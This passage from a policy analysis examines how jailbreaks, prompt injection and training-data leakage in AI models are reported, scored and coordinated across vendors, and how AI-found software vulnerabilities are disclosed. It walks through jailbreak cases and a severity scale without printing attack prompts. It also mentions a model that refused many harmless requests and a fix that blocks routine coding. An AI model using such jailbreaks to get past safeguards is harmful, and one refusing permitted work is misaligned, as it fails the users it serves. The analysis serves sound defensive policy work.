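The new state laws on AI don't fill these gaps. None of the ten state bills that disclose.io examined, including the four that are now law, has a safe harbour for researchers, though the bills don't make researchers liable for anything. Draft federal guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a disclosure policy with a safe harbour for outside safety researchers, but developers don't have to follow it.

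Companies that adopt HackerOne's model promise for AI research agree not to take legal action against researchers acting in good faith, and to support them if third parties do so over authorised work. When a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, HackerOne refers them to common practice in security research, which is a fairer test than the company's "sole determination". A law that made disclosure policies compulsory could require each policy to include this promise.

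### Do written reports invite lawsuits?

Some developers may prefer not to receive reports, because a written record shows that they knew about a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this gives companies a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI backed away after public criticism, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

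There is only weak evidence that this fear affects how developers handle reports. OpenAI evidently cares about liability, but it also pays people to send it written accounts of flaws. SpaceXAI may have stayed silent because its inbox was badly staffed.

The objection is also stronger against records that a company creates itself, since a developer can avoid having a test result on file by never running the test. An outsider's report exists whether or not the company answers it, and the sender has a dated copy. If someone is later hurt, a company that ignored a warning will usually look worse in court than one that replied and fixed the flaw. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't help much, since a court can generally order a company to hand over the documents anyway.

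US evidence law already protects part of the process. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. If a developer receives a report in March, someone is harmed in June and the developer fixes the flaw in July, the plaintiff can't use the fix to prove negligence but can still use the March report as evidence against the company.

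A legislature could protect the March report too, but unconditional protection would give companies less reason to act on the reports they receive. It could instead limit the protection to companies that acknowledged the report on time and fixed the flaw within a reasonable period. Courts would still have to decide what period is reasonable for a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix completely.

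## Flaws in the model itself

The process that curl followed assumes that people can agree the reported behaviour is a flaw, that the vendor can reproduce it, that one vendor is responsible for it, that a patch removes it, and that publishing it after the patch is safe. These assumptions hold well enough for most software, but they are much weaker for jailbreaks, prompt injection and training-data leakage (where a model repeats text it memorised during training, such as personal details or a newspaper article).

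### Deciding what counts as a flaw

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the definition of a vulnerability behind the CVE catalogue: a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that explains how to build a weapon may fall outside this definition, since it has leaked nobody's data and is still running.

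People also expect models to make some mistakes. A user who reports one spam message that got through a filter gives the vendor almost nothing to act on, and even thousands of such messages may only call for more training data. But a simple method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting. At the other extreme, some outputs are unacceptable even once. Cattell and colleagues think people have to judge case by case where a behaviour falls in this range.

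Whether a flaw in a model counts as a security vulnerability can depend on what the model is connected to. Prompt injection does little harm to a chatbot that can only generate text, but it was a critical flaw in Copilot, which can read email. Microsoft's bounty terms reflected this by excluding prompt injection unless it reached other users' privileged information.

Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, tries to set a general test for security vulnerabilities in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A reproducible flaw counts as one if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Universal jailbreaks qualify, as do the most severe weaknesses in safeguards against hacking or biological misuse, and Transluce warns developers about these before it publishes. It classes most other problems with how a model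 behaves as behavioural flaws and handles them under different rules.

### Reproducing a result that varies

A model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. Suppose a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts. An engineer who tries it ten times has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing nothing wrong, and may then close the report. With 30 attempts, the chance falls to about 4%. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports about a model's outputs include how often the bad output appears.

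Reporting how often a failure occurs also protects the vendor, because someone who runs a thousand prompts and submits only the three worst answers can make a sound model look terrible. But a vendor can abuse this argument by rejecting a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company can check.

A model may have changed by the time anyone investigates a reported flaw. People who use a model through a website often can't see which version they are using, and once the vendor fixes a flaw, outsiders can no longer reproduce it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and from where. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

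Engineers can often confirm a flaw in ordinary software without exploiting it, for example by checking a version number. CSET's *Securing AI* notes that this seems less true of machine learning, which makes working demonstrations more important. For the worst jailbreaks, a demonstration means producing dangerous text and finding an expert who can tell whether it is accurate. If a flaw lets a model produce child sexual abuse material, even possessing the evidence may be a crime, and few reporting forms warn about that.

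### Flaws with several owners

A flaw in one general-purpose model often exists in others, probably because developers train them in similar ways on similar data. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable".

A 2025 case shows how a coordinator handles jailbreaks that affect several companies' models. David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the first worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the second on seven of them, with almost identical wording each time. CERT/CC notified five companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25. The first five had 50 days to respond, and X had 17.

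CERT/CC reached all seven companies listed in the public record, but only DeepSeek sent a statement. DeepSeek called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The record marks DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak and the status of the other six as "unknown". CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but the record doesn't list which ones.

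*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Yet vendors can't assume that they share a weakness. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that two of four leading models withstood its tests, while the other two were each broken for under $300. Somebody therefore has to try the same jailbreak on each model to find out which developers are affected. Companies that build products on those models should also be told, but they often don't disclose that they use them, so even a conscientious reporter can't list everyone who should know.

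### Fixes that block most attempts

Stefan Eissing's patch removed the faulty logic from curl, but a model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its developer can instead retrain it or add a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests and answers.

OpenAI has had to make both kinds of repair to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found two vulnerabilities that could let an attacker control a session remotely or impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI responded with something closer to a programme of work than a patch, changing its products, its policy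 enforcement and the training of its classifiers.

Such work can never be complete. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, which matters more in practice. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in January 2026 an Anthropic defence survived more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. In April, AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Testers had better methods by then, so the figures can't be used to rank the two companies, but they show that an imperfect defence can be worth having and that its value can drop quickly.

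With training-data leakage, a filter can stop the model from repeating a memorised text, but the model still contains it, and removing it reliably may mean retraining. Cattell and colleagues point out that a fix in one version of a model may not carry over to the next, so the flaw can return. If the developer has released the weights, it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Publishing after the fix

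The most practical reason to publish an advisory is to get users to install an update, and users of a hosted chatbot have none to install. Publishing is also riskier, because attackers can vary a full prompt until it gets past gaps in the fix, and the prompt may still work unchanged on a competitor's model.

Keeping flaws secret can also harm users. CSET argues that disclosures about machine learning should do more to inform users, since most are written for vendors. When researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT in 2023, they told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published. People whose details might be in the training data had an interest in knowing it could be extracted, but much less use for the exact prompt. For most model flaws, a notice could therefore give the type of flaw, the models affected, how often the attack worked and how much the fix blocks, and leave out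 the text of the attack.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, proposed by Cattell and colleagues, is the oldest of three detailed proposals for adapting CVD. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". The vendor has to write down that intent and scope in an extended version of the model card, a standard document describing a model. The intent consists of a mission statement and, where possible, measurable targets. The scope lists known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within a year.

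One of their sample cards states that an image generator produces pictures free of demographic bias and shows each profession with its US demographic mix. Suppose a user asks for 50 pictures of surgeons and gets 49 men. The user submits the prompts and pictures and argues that they violate the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour is within scope and contrary to the stated intent. It may reply that the user picked the 50 pictures out of thousands.

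In ordinary CVD, a reporter whom the vendor turns away can only go public. Here the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could ask the vendor for its own figures and examine them in confidence. If the panel sided with the reporter, the flaw would be officially recognised and the vendor would have to start work on it. Recognised flaws would go into a catalogue modelled on CVE. Software would check the submitted samples, keep them, and run them again on later versions in case the flaw came back.

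The panel is the best part of this design because it takes the decision away from the company that would be embarrassed by the flaw. The model card is the weak part, because a vendor that promises little in it will have few flaws that count. Another sample scope statement reads "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." A company can similarly comply with SB 53 by publishing a vague framework. Cattell and colleagues partly address this weakness with a "common use" clause, which brings reports about a purpose into scope once a set share of users relies on the model for it, whether or not the vendor intended that use. The clause would cover people who ask a general chatbot for medical advice, but it would do less about weapons, because very few people ask about them.

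### A standard report and FLARE-AI

Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors that focuses more on getting reports to the right people. A standard AI Flaw Report would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and include tags to help recipients prioritise. Reporters would send it to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone affected, from suppliers of training data to app developers and government agencies, before the public was told. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

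Nobody has built that center, but FLARE-AI, which several of the same people helped design, provides the form and some of the routing. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, only three of which accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while a MITRE form had 53. The team found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. It also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that reporters wanted a short form while recipients wanted a thorough one.

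The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the reporter answers yes to the third, the form ends the submission and directs them to the proper authorities. The finished report is in a format that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or choose recipients from a list of developers, databases and coordinators.

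One of those recipients is CERT/CC. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, explains that the report enters the system CERT/CC uses for software vulnerabilities, and that its staff review it with an AI incident team from the same institute. If the flaw warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies and can issue a CVE number or a public note.

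There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried prototypes by filing reports about real flaws they had found earlier, and the team fixed what confused them, such as ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that gathering reports in one place could attract thieves, though keeping no central store reduces that danger. FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

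### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a widely used model went offline because of a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

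How dangerous the jailbreak was remains disputed. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak and said that in later tests, every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic's account has some outside support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, thought the prompts supported defensive work. Security teams often write such demonstrations to understand and fix a flaw.

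Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 already refused an unusually wide "safety margin" of probably harmless requests at launch, and the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The fix therefore inconveniences programmers, though the technique it blocks may never have been dangerous.

### Scoring a jailbreak

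Software vendors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after Fable 5 returned. It has four measures:

| Measure | Scores high if | Scores low if |
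|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | One or two attempts are enough | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It takes months of expert work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

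The sum gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse in combination with another.

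Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell then, before any other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's tests of the other models were sound, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored at or near the bottom.

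The score depends heavily on which tools the assessor chooses for comparison, and for now the assessor is usually the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, want an independent expert to hear appeals, with published figures on how often the company overrules the expert. Under the discoverability measure, a jailbreak also scores lower while its finder stays quiet, which gives the developer one more reason to prefer silence.

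CNAS proposed a different set of measures a few days earlier. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's, but CNAS also considers whether the jailbreak lasts through a long conversation or through extended work by an AI agent. Resilient Cyber adds that scoring the technique alone leaves out what the model can access. The same jailbreak matters far more on an agent with access to a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. For a similar reason, CISA, the cybersecurity authority for US civilian agencies, stopped basing repair deadlines on CVSS scores and adopted a method that gives more weight to circumstances, such as whether attackers are using the vulnerability. A law that tied a developer's duties to a CJS level would repeat the mistake that CISA recently corrected.

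There may soon be too many scales for rating AI vulnerabilities. OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing a general one. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating in the style of CVSS. Anthropic's draft scale covers only hacking, so it can't grade a jailbreak that gets help with a pathogen.

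### One jailbreak on three vendors' models

Suppose a researcher, Noor, finds a jailbreak that gets hacking help from a model made by one company, Alder. It works in 12 of 40 attempts. Noor doesn't know that it also works on models from two other companies, Birch and Cedar.

Noor reports the jailbreak to Alder on March 2. Alder's engineers reproduce it, rate it as medium severity and, on March 16, add a classifier that blocks nearly all their test attempts. They thank Noor and tell no one else. In May, with Alder's consent, Noor publishes a general description. Within a day, people work out the method and use it on Birch's model, which Birch learns from social media. A more cautious Noor might have tested all three models and reported to all three developers, but Birch's policy excludes jailbreaks and Cedar's reporting address sends only an automatic reply.

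Suppose Noor sends the report to a coordinator instead. The coordinator runs the jailbreak on a dozen models and finds that it works on 30% of attempts with Alder's, 55% with Birch's and 5% with Cedar's. On March 6 it notifies all three companies and proposes to publish on April 20. Alder adds its classifier on March 16 as before, but this time shares the classifier's training examples, and Birch has a similar classifier running a week later. Cedar replies that jailbreaks aren't vulnerabilities and does nothing.

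The coordinator can also grade the flaw more fairly. If each company scored it alone, each might rate the capability gain as low because an attacker could get the same help from the other two. The coordinator can see that the help from all three depends on the same jailbreak, and can compare the output with what people can get without it.

On April 20 the coordinator still has to decide what to do about Cedar. If it publishes the prompt, it exposes Cedar's users and anyone an attacker targets with that model. If it waits, everyone else stays uninformed because of Cedar's refusal. The best choice is probably a notice that names the three models, gives the share of attempts that still succeed on each, and withholds the prompt. Many more people knew the secret in those seven weeks than when Noor told only Alder, so a leak was more likely. This version also has no way to make Cedar act, just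 as six of the seven companies in the 2025 case could not be made to explain themselves.

### Who should run a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would take reports all year, grade them on one scale, and notify every affected developer and relevant government bodies at once. It would pay reporters from a fund supported by the developers, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long fixes took. CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other models and authorise its publication.

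A government body might find it easier to get companies to answer. But researchers could reasonably hesitate to send reports to an intelligence agency that would then decide whether they may publish, and after the Fable 5 episode a company may fear losing a product because of a report. An independent body would avoid both problems but would depend on developers for money and cooperation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information about such weaknesses under an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to disclose how much they use that agreement.

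### Whether a mandate should cover model flaws

The first argument for leaving model flaws out is that they have no complete fix. The UK's AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). A law that required developers to eliminate reported jailbreaks would put all of them in breach. They would respond by blocking more requests, including legitimate questions from people such as those who defend networks.

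AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre welcomed disclosure programmes for safeguard weaknesses but warned that sorting the reports could be a considerable burden (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*). A company legally required to investigate every rude answer would have less time to investigate dangerous answers. Some complaints would concern political bias, and a regulator that ruled on those would be deciding what a chatbot may say about politics.

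However, a duty limited to conventional vulnerabilities would mostly require large developers to do what they already do. It would cover their websites and servers but miss weaknesses specific to AI, including those that could help someone build a weapon. Voluntary disclosure is also weakest where several companies share a flaw, because each has a commercial reason not to warn its rivals. Governments will act on jailbreaks whether or not a law mentions them. The Commerce Department had no established process for judging Amazon's report, and used export controls.

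Most objections are to a duty to fix flaws, or to a duty that covers every flaw. A narrower law could apply to jailbreaks that broadly defeat safeguards against serious hacking or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and to prompt injection or leakage that exposes people's data. Developers would have to accept reports of these flaws, acknowledge them, test them, and tell a coordinator if other companies' models might share the flaw. They would publish how many reports they received and how much their fixes block, without promising to block every attack.

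Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, without its requirement that a specific, feasible fix exist, would be a reasonable starting point for the statute's wording. That requirement suits an evaluator deciding whom to warn in advance, but in a statute it would let a developer refuse reports of jailbreaks it did not know how to stop.

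## When the developer's model finds flaws in other people's software

In outbound disclosure, a developer whose model finds vulnerabilities in other people's software reports them, and someone else, often a volunteer, has to write the patches. A single flaw needs no special arrangements. For example, Andrew Nesbitt, working with Mythos, sent curl one report and waited for the release. A developer with thousands of findings has to work out which are real, which are urgent, how many a project can handle and when to tell the public.

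### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain important software search it for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

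Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Early on, it found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic says automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

The model produces only candidates. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce a candidate, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the project. Other findings go to maintainers without this check. On its public dashboard, Anthropic gave these totals for the year to November 2, 2026:

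| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced a candidate | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report after this review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received a report without it | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may never fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that three totals fell in November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of the company's other findings.

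Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than at judging how severe they are. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it had rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but reviewers agreed with the rating for only 62%. If someone had used the model's ratings to decide what to fix first, over a third of the reports they prioritized would have been false or overrated.

Maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed patches that came without an advisory. But the company acknowledged in May that Mythos Preview was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". It also hasn't reported many of the flaws it has confirmed, for lack of capacity. Those flaws have no disclosure deadline, because the disclosure period begins when the maintainer receives the report.

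In May, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that withholding the details amounted to saying "trust us". Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the text but changes completely if anyone alters a word. When Anthropic later publishes a flaw, readers can compute the hash of the details and check that it matches the ledger entry. The ledger can't show that an unpublished finding is real or that the list is complete. Readers must also take the commitment dates partly on trust, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared.

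### Three outbound policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Project Zero have all published rules for the flaws they find in other people's products. The table sets out Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, as it will apply to reports from January 1, 2027, beside OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which predates the cuts that Silvanovich announced:

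| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to fix** | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | No fixed period | 90 days |
| **Extension** | 14 days on request, if the maintainer is making progress | Case by case | 14 days on request, if a patch will be ready by then |
| **Flaws under attack** | 7 days, with up to 7 more | May publish on credible evidence | 7 days, with up to 3 more |
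| **After a patch** | Usually 30 days before full technical details | Usually publishes only with the vendor's consent | 30 days before details |
| **No reply** | Coordinator after 15 days, publication at the deadline | May publish, or tell bodies such as CISA | Publication at the deadline |

Anthropic's disclosure policy covers open-source software, and closed software only where Anthropic has permission to test it. OpenAI's also covers commercial products, including flaws OpenAI notices while using them. Both companies have a person review AI-generated findings before sending them, though Anthropic promises this only "generally". Anthropic also promises to label these reports, attach a candidate patch where it can, and agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

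When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer. Because severity determines the deadline, a maintainer who rates a serious flaw as medium gains 15 days. This deference may be tolerable, since the maintainer knows the software best, but it gives an overworked team a reason to underrate flaws.

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn opposite conclusions about disclosure deadlines from models' growing ability to find bugs. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open because its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Anthropic shortened its deadlines because other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. Both are right about the trend, but OpenAI's reason concerns repair time, and attackers can still find a flaw during a longer repair.

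Willis (2025) announced Project Zero's public list of deadlines as a trial. The list names the vendor and product within about a week of a report, without technical details. The trial also included Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. The aim is to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, because these companies often take a long time to adopt existing fixes.

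The curl flaw from May took 49 days from report to release, longer than either deadline in Anthropic's new 2027 policy. If Anthropic had sent that report under the policy, a 14-day extension would have been enough for a flaw of medium or low severity, but not for a high or critical one.

Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. In June, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished. In November, Anthropic confirmed that it was holding overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Publishing an unfixed critical flaw on schedule might have been worse for users. But *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that those flaws had already remained unfixed past the 90-day deadline, which was three times as long as the new one.

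### The maintainers' side

False reports and large numbers of valid reports both burden maintainers, but they need different remedies. Maintainers lose time disproving false reports. Ending bounty payments, as curl did, removes a strong reason to invent flaws, but it does little to reduce the number of valid reports from a company that isn't seeking bounties.

Valid reports are a growing part of maintainers' workload. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) claims that the reports maintainers receive from language models have gone from "mostly slop" to high quality. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, though curl's advisory crediting Mythos gives it some support. Good reports still take work to handle, and several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of capacity. Some asked it to slow down.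 High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, presumably not counting those still unpatched.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which opened in October, sends the model's findings to enrolled projects without human review. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that this solves Anthropic's problem by moving triage to the maintainers, and that whether it helps them depends on how much time they have. The service is voluntary, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends it only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it seems fair. The 3,225 reports that skipped outside review are harder to defend, because Anthropic doesn't claim that maintainers asked for all of them and warns that they may include false positives.

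### A queue that keeps growing

Suppose a small volunteer team can fix four flaws a week and usually receives three reports a week. An AI developer then starts scanning the project, and the team now receives six valid reports a week.

The backlog grows by two a week. After *n* weeks there are 2*n* reports waiting, so a new one waits 2*n*/4, or *n*/2, weeks before anyone starts on it. The wait passes 30 days in the ninth week. If three false reports also arrive each week, and disproving each takes a third as long as a fix, the team has time for only three fixes a week and falls behind twice as fast:

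| Situation | Fixes per week | Backlog growth per week | Wait passes 30 days | Wait passes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six valid reports a week | 4 | 2 | Week 9 | Week 26 |
| The same, plus three false ones | 3 | 3 | Week 5 | Week 13 |
| Six valid reports with patches good enough to speed up the work by half | 6 | 0 | Never | Never |
| The finder sends only four a week | 4 | 0 | Never | Never |

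A longer deadline only postpones the failure. The team can protect users from the worst flaws by fixing them first. If two of the six weekly reports are serious, it can fix those immediately, along with two of the other four. But the backlog of less serious reports still grows by two a week, so by the seventh week a new one waits more than 45 days. This strategy also depends on accurate severity ratings, which the model doesn't reliably provide.

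Pacing, in the last row, moves the queue to the finder's servers. The finder still discovers six flaws a week, and after a year it holds 104 that the maintainers don't know about. No deadline applies to those flaws, and a thief could steal the whole list. Only the usable patches reduce the number of unfixed flaws, and they help only if someone trustworthy has time to check them.

### Weaknesses that no vendor can patch

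On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help secure the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so even a program that follows the standard perfectly has them, and there is no faulty line of code to correct and no single vendor to notify. Fixing them requires replacing the algorithms, in every product and network that uses them, with newer ones designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies expect to finish doing this in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

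The US government learned of the findings first. The companies say they reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, but they are withholding the exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the findings stayed secret. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard from its American partner through classified channels. The head of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, said his company had also received a briefing.

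The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They didn't identify the algorithms. The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

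There is a practical argument for that order of notification. CERT/CC warns that each additional party makes a leak more likely, which is a serious risk when almost every company on the internet is an affected vendor. Even the name of the affected software could help an attacker who has a capable model and needs a target.

The silence also caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a "messy and confusing" process in which people speculated about the findings, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Many people confused the secret findings with Anthropic's unrelated published work on lattice cryptography. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems.

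The secrecy was also incomplete. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Whether or not he is right, skilled attackers can read the same guidance, while an ordinary company still doesn't know which of its systems to replace first. The case for secrecy is strongest for the method of attack and weaker for the names of the affected algorithms, once the government has told people what to remove.

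Soghoian is also concerned about the NSA receiving the findings. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks foreign ones, so an unpublished weakness is useful to it. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the agency had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Soghoian would rather have independent cryptographers be briefed and free to speak, with the standards agency NIST speaking for the government. That arrangement would suit the problem better, because a standards body has to explain which algorithms people should stop using and gains nothing from keeping the others weak.

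Anthropic's outbound policy offers little guidance on flaws in mathematics, because there is no vendor to work with. For flaws that require changes to a specification, the company promises to agree on a timeline with the vendor.

### Whether a mandate should cover finders

A law that binds only vendors leaves much of this process to the finder. An AI developer can hold thousands of confirmed flaws in software that hospitals and banks use, and decide when to report them. If someone stole the list, it would put users at risk who had never dealt with the company. OpenAI reserves the right to depart from its policy, and Anthropic has already departed from its own deadlines. Schneier also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, many more companies could soon hold such lists, and some will have no policy.

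The main argument against requiring finders to report flaws is that it could worsen maintainers' backlog. A company required to report every finding within days would send maintainers all 37,966 candidates without checking them first. A developer could also avoid the duty by not looking for flaws, which would leave them for attackers to find. Applying the duty to independent researchers would burden people who work unpaid and already face legal risk. And if the law required finders to report first to a government agency (some laws do require reports to governments), that agency would accumulate details of unfixed flaws.

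Most of these problems come from a badly drafted duty. The duty could apply only to frontier developers and begin when a person has confirmed the flaw. Developers would have a short period to report serious flaws, unless the maintainer has asked for a slower pace, and would need the maintainer's consent before sending unreviewed findings. They would also publish how many confirmed flaws they haven't reported and the age of the oldest, which Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show directly. Developers would still be tempted not to look for flaws, though they have their own reasons to test what their models can do.

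Such a duty would not cover flaws that customers find with a developer's model. Anthropic's policy covers what Anthropic discovers, so it didn't bind Nesbitt. Extending the law to every chatbot user would be unworkable, but the law could stop developers from forbidding users to disclose flaws. Glasswing's original terms kept partners' findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic let partners share their findings with maintainers, regulators and the public, subject to responsible disclosure.

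### Early access for defenders

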